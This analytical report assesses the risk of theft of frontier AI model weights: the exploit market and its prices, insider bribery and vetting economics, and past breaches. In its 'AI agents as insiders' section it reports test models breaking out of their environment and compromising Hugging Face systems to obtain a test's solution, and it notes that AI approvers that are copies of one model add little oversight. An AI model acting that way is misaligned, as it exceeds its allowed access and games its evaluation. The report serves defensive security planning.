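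The restrictions could even make theft more attractive in one respect. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a finished one for a limited group, so a country that cannot get enough chips to train its own has more reason to steal one.

### Why unreleased models are a bigger prize

Open-weight models and distillation both depend on what labs choose to offer the public, and labs don't offer some of their strongest models. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model more capable than Mythos 5. Recent news about cryptography suggests how valuable such models might be to a state.

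On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

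Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods.

The public details are too limited to show how serious the discoveries are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards, or said whether the weaknesses break them or only undermine some of the mathematical assumptions behind them. The discoveries are separate from Anthropic's published papers on lattice cryptography, which describe theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods.

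The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. If an intelligence service could use a stolen model to find a practical way to break some of that encryption, it could read messages it had stored years earlier. It would keep this benefit even if a better open-weight model came out.

The theft would become less useful for reading new messages as targets changed their encryption, which they will do at very different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

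A spy might not need the weights for this purpose. A written description of an attack on encryption would be far smaller than a model, so a spy might get it from one researcher's laptop. And if two companies found weaknesses separately in recent months, a third, perhaps in China, could soon do the same. Stealing the model would still let a state look for other weaknesses, in systems it chooses, without waiting for its own labs to catch up.

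### Which thieves would settle for less

States can already do a good deal of military work with American models as ordinary customers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes a China-based defence researcher who used Claude to develop about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. At one point the default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer, drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo system.

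Such users risk exposure because the lab can see their requests, and some do not know they are taking this risk. Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, believing that Moonshot's own model would analyse it. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

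A state can keep its use of AI secret by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which is good enough for much routine work. Just Security cites research that found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Only stolen weights would give a state both secrecy and the best available abilities. They would also let it study a model that its adversary relies on and search privately for inputs that make the model fail. States therefore have the most to gain from theft, especially of an unreleased model.

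Rival companies have less reason to steal the weights. They want products to sell, and Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. Distillation helps a company build such a model under its own name, whereas it would have to hide a stolen model's origin from foreign customers and governments for as long as it sold the model. A company willing to commit espionage might well prefer to steal techniques, which are easier to conceal and also help with the next product.

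Most criminals need even less. The users Anthropic caught included financially motivated criminals and commercial spyware vendors, and none of the cases outside distillation involved its Fable or Mythos models. One operation defrauded people through a network of fake dating apps. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed would be good enough for much of this work. A criminal group that stole frontier weights would probably make more by selling or ransoming them than by running the model, so its profit would depend largely on what a state, a rival or the lab would pay.

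## What does it cost to break in?

A state that wants to steal a frontier model's weights has to compare their value with the cost of reaching them. Part of that cost has a market price, because governments, spyware firms and criminals buy exploits, which are methods of using a software flaw to gain access or control.

Many break-ins don't require an expensive exploit. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of the exploit trade, Ablon and Bogart (2017) note that most attacks use flaws that already have a fix, and that deceptive emails to employees often work without any flaw. Zero-days, which have no fix yet, are most useful against a target that keeps its software up to date, as an AI lab should.

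### How the trade works

Researchers who find a software flaw can take it to one of three markets. In the white market, they report it to the software's maker, often for a reward called a bug bounty. In the grey market they sell it to governments and defence contractors, and in the black market to criminals. Bounty hunters often need only show that a flaw is real, but governments want an exploit that works reliably on many versions of the software, which far fewer people can build. The experts Ablon and Bogart consulted thought there were between 300 and 3,000 researchers at the top level, while the bounty platform Bugcrowd alone had more than 26,000 members.

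A top researcher who finds a serious security flaw can report it to the product's maker or sell it to a broker. The maker usually pays less, but it fixes the flaw and may credit the researcher publicly. The broker pays for a finished exploit and for silence, then sells the exploit to a government agency or a private client without telling the maker.

A researcher's silence is worth paying for because once the software's maker learns of a flaw, it can fix it, and the exploit stops working on updated systems. Fortune (2016) reported that one buyer, Exodus Intelligence, offered researchers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet. An exploit is also worth more when only one customer has it. Each additional customer who uses it increases the chance that a victim will notice it, and a hostile government that buys a copy can protect its own computers against it.

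Buyers generally demand exclusive rights to an exploit, and some sellers lease exploits for about two years instead of selling them. Neither side can easily enforce the terms. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties, and well-connected developers preferred to deal with governments directly.

### What buyers say they will pay

Published prices for exploits depend on the target and on how much the victim has to do. A zero-click exploit needs no action from the victim, while a one-click exploit needs one, such as opening a link. A full chain combines several exploits to take over a whole device.

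SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* summarizes the last full price list that the broker Crowdfense published, in 2024. SecurityWeek reported the offers of Operation Zero, a Russian broker, and *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* covers a newer firm, Advanced Security Solutions. The table compares these offers with the bounties Apple pays for flaws in its own products.

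| Target | Buyer | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Crowdfense, 2024 | $5 million to $7 million |
| Apple device, zero-click chain | Apple's bounty | Up to $2 million |
| Apple device, one-click chain | Apple's bounty | Up to $1 million |
| Android phone | Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $5 million |
| iPhone or Android phone | Operation Zero, 2023 | Up to $20 million |
| Any smartphone | Advanced Security Solutions, 2025 | Up to $20 million |
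| iMessage or WhatsApp | Crowdfense, 2024 | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari browser | Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome browser | Crowdfense, 2024 | Up to $3 million |
| Telegram | Operation Zero, 2025 | Up to $500,000 for one-click, $1.5 million for zero-click and $4 million for a full chain |

Apple's bounties used to be much lower, at $1 million for a zero-click chain and $250,000 for a one-click chain. Crowdfense still offers at least two and a half times as much as Apple does for an iPhone exploit. Apple may not have to match that to attract researchers, since some would rather see a flaw fixed than sell it to a spy agency.

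Brokers' prices have also risen. Zerodium, one of the first brokers to publish a price list, offered up to $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015. By 2019 Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and in 2024 it offered up to $7 million. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million for tools* attributes the rise partly to demand and partly to better security, which makes phones harder to hack. But in 2019 Zerodium cut its top iPhone offer by $500,000 to $2 million, while offering $2.5 million for Android. CERT-EU (2019) suggested this may have been because Android's security was improving faster.

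List prices advertise what a buyer would pay for the best possible exploit, so they are a poor guide to what buyers usually pay. A source in the trade doubted that Operation Zero would pay its full list price for a Telegram exploit, according to CyberInsider. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, has claimed that rivals probably pay more than their public lists suggest. Ablon and Bogart heard that sellers commonly exaggerate their prices to people who might publish them. They found that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Large payments do happen, if Crowdfense is right that it once paid researchers $4.5 million in two months.

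The lists also concentrate on phones and browsers. An employee's phone might be a way into an AI lab, but the attacker would probably also need flaws in the lab's network equipment or cloud software, and far fewer prices for those are public.

### The executive who sold to a Russian broker

The criminal case against Peter Williams provides a rare look at an actual sale of exploit components. Williams, an Australian, was an executive at Trenchant, the hacking-tools subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and select allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to Operation Zero, whose clients include the Russian government.

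Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. The US government imposed sanctions on Zelenyuk and Operation Zero the same day, in what Baker McKenzie describes as the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American intellectual property.

Williams sold the tools for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). eSecurity Planet's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Brokerage* puts the payment at about $1.3 million, the same amount the judge ordered him to forfeit. The broker may have promised more than it had paid by the time of his arrest. The two figures work out to roughly $160,000 to $500,000 per component, far below the millions that Operation Zero advertises.

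These may not be normal prices, because a component can be less useful than a finished exploit and a thief has few buyers to choose from. But paying an insider can be a cheap substitute for hacking. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) valued the stolen secrets at $35 million, and the broker, Operation Zero, paid between 4 and 11 percent of that.

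The case also shows that a customer who pays for exclusivity has little way of knowing whether it is getting it. SecurityWeek reported that Williams blamed a Trenchant developer for leaking Chrome exploits and fired him. Meanwhile, the broker had tools that Trenchant had built for the US and its allies.

### How long an exploit stays useful

An exploit that works for years is worth much more than one that stops working next month. The best public data on how long exploits last come from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from an anonymous research group they called BUSBY. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so the collection should resemble part of a state's arsenal.

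The researchers searched public databases, mailing lists and other sources to see whether anyone else had found and disclosed the same flaws. The 127 exploits with complete enough dates lasted an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found the flaws. A quarter of them lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a statistical model. It assumes that an exploit faces the same risk of disclosure at every age, which the study estimated at 0.145 per year. The average life is then:

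1 ÷ 0.145 ≈ 6.9 years

The model implies that about 13.5 percent of exploits would die in their first year, but about 21 percent did. The average lifetime is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years.

Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile in the median year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years. These low rates suggest that two skilled groups searching the same software will mostly find different flaws, which helps a state that wants to keep its exploits secret.

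Brown, of Exodus, disputed the long average in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, saying that in his experience the average was closer to one year and the maximum three. Exploits in the study that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, which partly explains the difference. A state that develops its own exploits may therefore get much longer use from them than one that buys them.

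Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises another problem with the study, which measured only how often flaws became public. A spy agency would also want to know how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, but public records can't show this.

AI has probably made the 6.9-year average obsolete. By April 2026, AI models had identified thousands of zero-days in commonly used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*. If two groups search the same program with similar models, they may find many of the same flaws, and each flaw the software's maker fixes could disable an exploit that a state holds. Calculating a new average would require recent records like BUSBY's, which spy agencies and their suppliers have little reason to share.

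### What an attacker would have to spend

On RAND's scale, an OC3 attacker, such as a criminal syndicate, has up to $1 million for one operation, and an OC4 state attacker has up to $10 million. The table compares those budgets with the price of three exploits. Three is an illustrative number, since a real operation might need more or none.

| Basis for the price | Price each | Price of three | Share of OC3 budget | Share of OC4 budget |
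|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone, 2017 estimate | $30,000 | $90,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Top of the usual government-market range, 2017 | $100,000 | $300,000 | 30% | 3% |
| Average received by Williams | $162,500 | $487,500 | 49% | 5% |
| Crowdfense's top price for Chrome | $3 million | $9 million | 900% | 90% |

Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost by assuming that a developer on $150,000 a year takes 30 days to find a flaw and 22 days to turn it into an exploit. Their estimate includes overheads but leaves out equipment and failed searches, so the true cost of development must be higher.

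A criminal group could afford the set at ordinary prices but not at Crowdfense's top price, which would use up nearly all of even an OC4 budget. The group would also have to pay for an implant, the software that keeps access open and carries out the attacker's tasks after an exploit gets them in. One estimate in the study put the cost of an implant at $1 million, which is the whole OC3 budget.

These market prices are a misleading guide to a state's costs. RAND cautions against judging a system's security by the full cost of an attack, because states build tools once and use them many times. Attacking one more target costs much less than starting from nothing. An OC4 attacker that already has suitable exploits could spend its $10 million on other parts of the operation.

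Press reports put US spending on exploits at $25 million in 2013 and the number of cyber operations by US spy agencies at 231 in 2011. If the two years were similar, the agencies spent roughly $110,000 on exploits per operation, less than a twentieth of Crowdfense's top price for a single Chrome exploit. Many of those operations may have needed no purchased exploit, so spending may have varied widely from one operation to another.

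Reusing an exploit still has a cost, because the target might catch it and tell the maker. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a state owns a set of exploits that would cost $9 million to replace. If one more attack carries a 2 percent chance of exposing the whole set, the expected loss is $180,000:

0.02 × $9 million = $180,000

If the target's monitoring is good enough to make the chance of detection 50 percent, the expected loss is $4.5 million. A lab can therefore make an attack more expensive even if it can't keep the state out. This will not deter a state that values the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, but it gives the state a reason to try a cheaper route first, such as an old flaw or a stolen password.

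### Does AI make attacks cheaper?

Finding software flaws used to require rare skills, but evidence from 2026 suggests it now requires much less expertise. Anthropic's September threat report describes two Chinese undergraduates who had Claude search for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows, aimed at the built-in software of network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Of the exploits in the RAND study, BUSBY's professionals produced about 15 per year.

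The comparison overstates what the students achieved, because a possible flaw is far from a reliable exploit. Some of their findings may have been false alarms or useless to an attacker. Still, network equipment often stands between a company and the internet, so even a few real flaws could be valuable to someone trying to get into a lab.

AI also speeds up turning a flaw into a working exploit. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the time from discovering a flaw to confirming an exploit as 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. A drop is believable, but its size probably overstates how much AI has helped skilled attackers. BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to finishing an exploit was already 22 days, so experts can't have needed 9.7 months.

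Defenders can use the same models. Organisations with early access to Mythos could look for flaws in their own software before most attackers had a comparable model. Stanislav Fort, a former Anthropic and Google DeepMind researcher who founded the AI security company AISLE, told the Financial Times that old software contains a "finite repository" of flaws and that researchers were already finding fewer of the worst ones. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, was less optimistic and said that someone could use Mythos to exploit flaws on a huge scale, faster than most organisations could fix them.

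Both could be right, since Fort was talking about how many flaws remain and Graham about how quickly people repair them. A maker that finds a flaw in an hour still has to write a fix, test it and get customers to install it. A published fix can even help attackers. Ablon and Bogart found that researchers rush to examine any part of a program where someone has just reported a flaw. Faster AI gives slow customers less time before attackers have a working exploit.

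Whether attacks become cheaper overall depends partly on whether the price of an exploit falls faster than its useful life. An attacker who always wants one working exploit for a particular program has to replace it whenever it stops working, so the average yearly cost is roughly the price divided by the useful life in years. The prices below and the six-month life are illustrative.

| Situation | Price | Average life | Yearly cost |
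|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1 million | 6.9 years | $145,000 |
| Makers find and fix flaws faster | $1 million | 6 months | $2 million |
| Attackers also find flaws more cheaply | $100,000 | 6 months | $200,000 |
| Attackers' costs fall further | $50,000 | 6 months | $100,000 |

In this example, an exploit lasts about one-fourteenth as long, so its price has to fall by more than a factor of 14 before permanent access gets cheaper. That could easily happen if new code introduces flaws as quickly as makers remove old ones. It is less likely if makers check their code with the best models before releasing it, because the remaining flaws would be hard for AI to detect.

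A thief who wants to steal one file cares much less about how long an exploit lasts, because it needs to work only once and a later fix does not remove an intruder who has already installed an implant. If finding exploits becomes cheaper, so does this thief's attack, unless the lab's software has so few flaws left that the search fails.

AI therefore probably helps criminals and smaller states more than the top cyber powers. Those powers could already find or buy the exploits they needed, and some of the exploits they have stockpiled may now stop working. A lab that used to worry mainly about a few intelligence services may have to plan for many more groups with similar tools.

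Old, widely used programs should become safer as their developers fix flaws. Newer and lesser-known software is more vulnerable, because researchers have always found flaws there fastest. AI labs depend on a good deal of this software, but they can reduce the risk by searching it with their own unreleased models, fixing what they find, and installing other developers' updates within hours.

The best models give defenders an advantage only while attackers have to use weaker ones. An attacker who stole the weights of a leading model would eliminate that advantage immediately, and could use the model to make the next break-in cheaper.

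## Can insiders be bought, planted or coerced?

A state that would struggle to break through a lab's software can look for someone who already has access. This can be cheap, as when Operation Zero bought Trenchant's tools from Peter Williams. RAND classes such methods as human intelligence, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

### How a state gets help from inside

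The most familiar route is bribery, in which a recruiter pays or persuades an employee to do something for an outsider. The employee may not realise that the payment is a bribe, as in RAND's example of a company that pays people to try its new product.

Extortion relies on threats to the employee or their relatives instead of payment. Recruiters can also create leverage by talking someone into a small breach of the rules, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report it unless the person does more.

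A state can also train an agent who then applies for a job. This is slow and expensive, but the state can do it before choosing a target because many organisations look for the same qualifications. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed information about weapons research to the Soviet Union.

Finally, attackers can gain access through a lab's investors or executives. An investor might use its stake to push the lab into a partnership that gives someone else access to its systems, and the lab may not realise what it has agreed to. In other cases executives knowingly grant the access, sometimes for money. Controls on ordinary employees do little to prevent access that executives have authorised.

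Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated stealing research ideas through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. Even an amateur can get a talkative researcher to reveal a secret, but can't get a model's weights that way.

### The price of a bribe

An employee who cares only about money will be tempted when a bribe is worth more than the expected loss from getting caught:

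bribe > chance of getting caught × what the employee would lose

The loss includes future pay, company shares and whatever the employee would give to stay out of prison. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a senior researcher has $20 million at stake and a 50 percent chance of getting caught. The price is then $10 million:

0.50 × $20 million = $10 million

A $10 million bribe would use the whole budget of an OC4 operation, but only 1 percent of an OC5 budget. If the authorities would also confiscate the bribe, the researcher has only a 50 percent chance of keeping it, so the price doubles to $20 million.

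Bribing a contractor with the same access but only $200,000 at stake would cost $100,000 on the original terms. An attacker can choose whom to approach, so the price of getting in depends on who with access would take the smallest bribe. High salaries for star researchers don't raise that price. Shares that employees receive over several years raise the price of bribing those who hold them, but less for someone who is about to leave anyway.

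### Why two approvers are better than one

The recruiter also runs a risk, because the employee might go straight to the security team. Suppose each person approached has a 40 percent chance of reporting it, and everyone else accepts. (This is generous to the attacker, since many people would refuse and keep quiet.) The attacker can then recruit one person unnoticed with probability 0.6. If nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval, the attacker needs two recruits, and the probability falls to 0.36:

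0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The attacker also has to pay twice, so the price rises from $10 million to $20 million.

A short access list gives the attacker fewer people to choose from. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2 percent of staff would help an outsider because of, say, debt or anger at their employer. The table gives the chance that a list contains at least one or two such people.

| People with access | At least one would help | At least two would help |
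|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 200 | 98% | 91% |

Two-person approval does little for a lab that gives 200 people access, because at least two of them would almost certainly help an attacker. If only ten people have access, it cuts the risk that an attacker finds enough willing insiders from 18 percent to about 2 percent. A lab therefore gets much more out of two-person approval if it first reduces the number of people with access.

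These figures assume that people decide independently. In practice, the second person may trust a colleague and approve a request without asking what it is for. A lab can reduce this problem by choosing the approver itself and requiring a written reason for each request.

### When money is not the motive

The assumption that 40 percent of people would report an approach may be too optimistic, because an employee who would report a foreign spy might not report someone who seems to share their views. RAND points out that recruiters can hide who they work for and invent a story that suits the employee's beliefs. For example, they might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that leaking information would slow it down.

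Some people will also spy for little or no money. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen, who spied on the FBI from within, claimed he did it purely for money, but people who knew him suspected other motives as well. An employee with a grievance may even want the company harmed, and so could ask for almost no money.

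Threats work differently because refusing also has bad consequences. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A higher salary doesn't protect an employee against such a threat. The employee needs someone they can tell without losing their job, and may also need a government to protect their relatives, since a company can rarely do that in another country.

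### The engineer who copied Google's chip designs

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software that helps chips train and run AI models efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job gave him access to confidential information about Google's data-centre hardware, the software that manages it and the models it supports. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account. The trade secrets in the case concerned chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

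Around the time he started, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He later founded his own company in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

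Google had cameras, two-factor logins and a system that recorded some transfers of data out of its network, but it still took about 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. He had copied the material into a notes application and turned it into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

In December 2023 Google noticed a new upload by Ding. He told an investigator that he had made it because he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, security staff received a tip about his business in Beijing, according to The Wire China. They went back through the logs and found the older uploads, evidence that Google had held for more than a year without anyone acting on it.

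Security footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge on three days that December to make it look as if Ding was in the office when he was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). Two-person approval is weak for the same reason, since someone may help a thief simply as a favour.

The FBI carried out a search the day before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Chhabria found no indication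 that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

The evidence therefore suggests that Ding wanted to start a business, not that a state had bought him. His lawyers argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised thief could go unnoticed for so long, a careful one with help from an intelligence service might do better. But Ding took documents, which are much easier to move unnoticed than weights.

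Each trade-secret conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

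Other sentences for stealing technology vary widely. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company, including secret technology for detecting missile launches, was sentenced to 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. An Israeli citizen who conspired to steal semiconductor designs was sentenced only to time served (The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*), while Williams received 87 months. The crimes are too different to compare closely, but an insider has no reason to expect a sentence near the maximum. For a researcher with millions of dollars in shares, losing the job may be a stronger deterrent than prison.

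### When staff leave for a rival

Companies can also acquire secrets by hiring people who know them. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, and a month later it sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging xAI staff to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)).

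Lin dismissed an amended version in June and did not allow another. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). She ruled that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

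These rulings concerned OpenAI's liability and did not settle whether Li took anything. In February he was also facing a criminal case, so anything he said in xAI's lawsuit could help prosecutors, but silence could count against him in the lawsuit (Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*).

Lin's standard is good for workers, who could hardly change jobs if they could never discuss their experience. It also means a lab can't rely on the courts to keep its techniques from a competitor. The courts would probably be more useful against a company caught with another lab's weights, which it could not pass off as a new employee's experience.

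### Support agents and remote workers

The Coinbase case shows how much damage low-paid insiders can do. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support agents to copy customer data. The agents could see names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but not passwords or private keys, and they could not move customers' money.

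In the preceding months, Coinbase's monitoring had caught support agents looking up data without a business reason, and the company had fired them. It recognised the incidents as parts of one campaign only after someone demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused to pay and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers. It estimated the incident's cost at $180 million to $400 million. Indian police arrested a former support agent that December.

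Coinbase could not get the data back by firing the agents. A lab would have the same problem if it caught an insider after the weights were stolen, so a high chance of catching the thief later is useful mainly as a deterrent. Coinbase was right, though, to keep its most valuable secrets out of the agents' reach, and a lab can do the same with its weights.

North Korea has shown how cheaply a state can place its people in jobs. In July 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 became suspicious when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware. The company said he had not reached any of its data, partly because new employees start with very limited access.

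Most such workers seem to want wages, which help fund the North Korean government. Christina Chapman, an American, kept company laptops running in her Arizona home so that the workers using them would appear to be in the United States. The scheme involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. FBI agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her home, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. In a separate case, prosecutors said someone overseas had gained access to export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

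RAND's experts gave attackers below OC4 very little chance of placing a candidate. The North Korean cases suggest that getting an ordinary remote job can be quite easy, using a stolen identity instead of years of training. Getting from that job to the weights is much harder. A lab can make both steps more difficult by meeting new employees in person and granting access slowly.

### What vetting costs

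Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting research ideas from states requires measures such as government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to change how a lab operates, and think some may be impossible without government help. Protecting weights is less disruptive because a lab can limit the strictest checks to the few people who can copy the weights.

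Delay is one of the main costs of vetting. Suppose vetting takes four months and a researcher's work is worth $3 million a year to the lab. Vetting each hire then costs $1 million in lost work, which comes to $20 million if the lab vets only the 20 people with access to the weights and $1 billion if it vets a staff of 1,000. These illustrative figures are upper limits, since new employees can do less sensitive work while they wait. However, some candidates will take a job at a lab that doesn't make them wait.

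Vetting also produces false alarms. If two of 1,000 employees were spies, and a check flagged 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of innocent people, it would flag one or two spies and about 50 innocent employees. About 97 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

These false alarms are likely to fall most heavily on researchers born abroad, especially in China. American labs employ many of them, and some have already seen the harm that unfair suspicion can do. A US judge acquitted the scientist Anming Hu after finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA over research grants. His lawyer told Times Higher Education that the FBI had been under orders to look for Chinese espionage and had "concocted a crime" (*China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*). Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was strong, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors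 would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*).

China threatens people abroad, sometimes through their families, and a lab cannot ignore that. But nationality is a poor guide to who will become a spy. Montes and Hanssen were American, and Williams, who sold to a Russian broker, is Australian.

Suspicion can also make a lab less secure. An employee who expects to lose their access, or their job, after reporting a threat has good reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, if the chance that someone reports an approach falls from 40 to 20 percent, the probability of recruiting two people unnoticed rises from 36 to 64 percent:

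0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

### AI agents as insiders

Labs now give AI agents some of the access that employees have, but salaries and the threat of prison don't deter agents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, with safeguards deliberately reduced, had got out of their test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*). The models were trying to get the solution to a cybersecurity test they were working on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials before the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the activity. Nobody reported a theft of weights, but the incident shows that an agent can cause a serious breach without a spy recruiting it. Two-person approval also adds little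 if both approvers are copies of the same model, because whatever leads one to approve a request will probably lead the other to approve it too. Requiring a human to approve any access to the weights would make the two decisions more independent, as long as the human has time to check what the agent is asking for.

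## What do breaches of other well-defended targets show?

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so the best evidence about how one might happen comes from breaches of other organisations. The table covers seven that had something valuable to protect, plenty of money and skilled opponents. Two of them are spy agencies, which are themselves among the world's strongest attackers.

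| Target | How the attacker got in | Time unseen | Who noticed | What the attacker took | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | A zero-day in employees' web browsers | Possibly months | Google | Intellectual property | Checks on machines already inside the network |
| NSA, 2016 | Not publicly known | Possibly three years | The world, when a group published the tools | Hacking tools | Not publicly known |
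| CIA, 2017 | An employee copied the files | About 11 months | The world, when WikiLeaks published them | Hacking tools | Activity monitoring; controls on portable drives |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Not publicly settled; its customers installed a tainted update | About nine months after the update | A customer | Emails and files from the customers | A check that the finished software matched its source code |
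| Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen signing key | About a month | A customer | Emails | Regular replacement of keys; records of genuine logins |
| Bybit, 2025 | A supplier's computer | Under three weeks | Bybit, once the money had gone | About $1.5 billion | An independent display of what staff were approving |
| Binance, 2026 | A tampered download and a fake job interview | Weeks to months | Binance, once money was leaving | About $6.3 billion | Narrower permissions for engineers |

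Four of the seven targets learned of their loss from someone else. Bybit and Binance found out quickly because money was missing. A lab whose weights had been copied would still have them, so it would not get the same warning.

### Google's early warning

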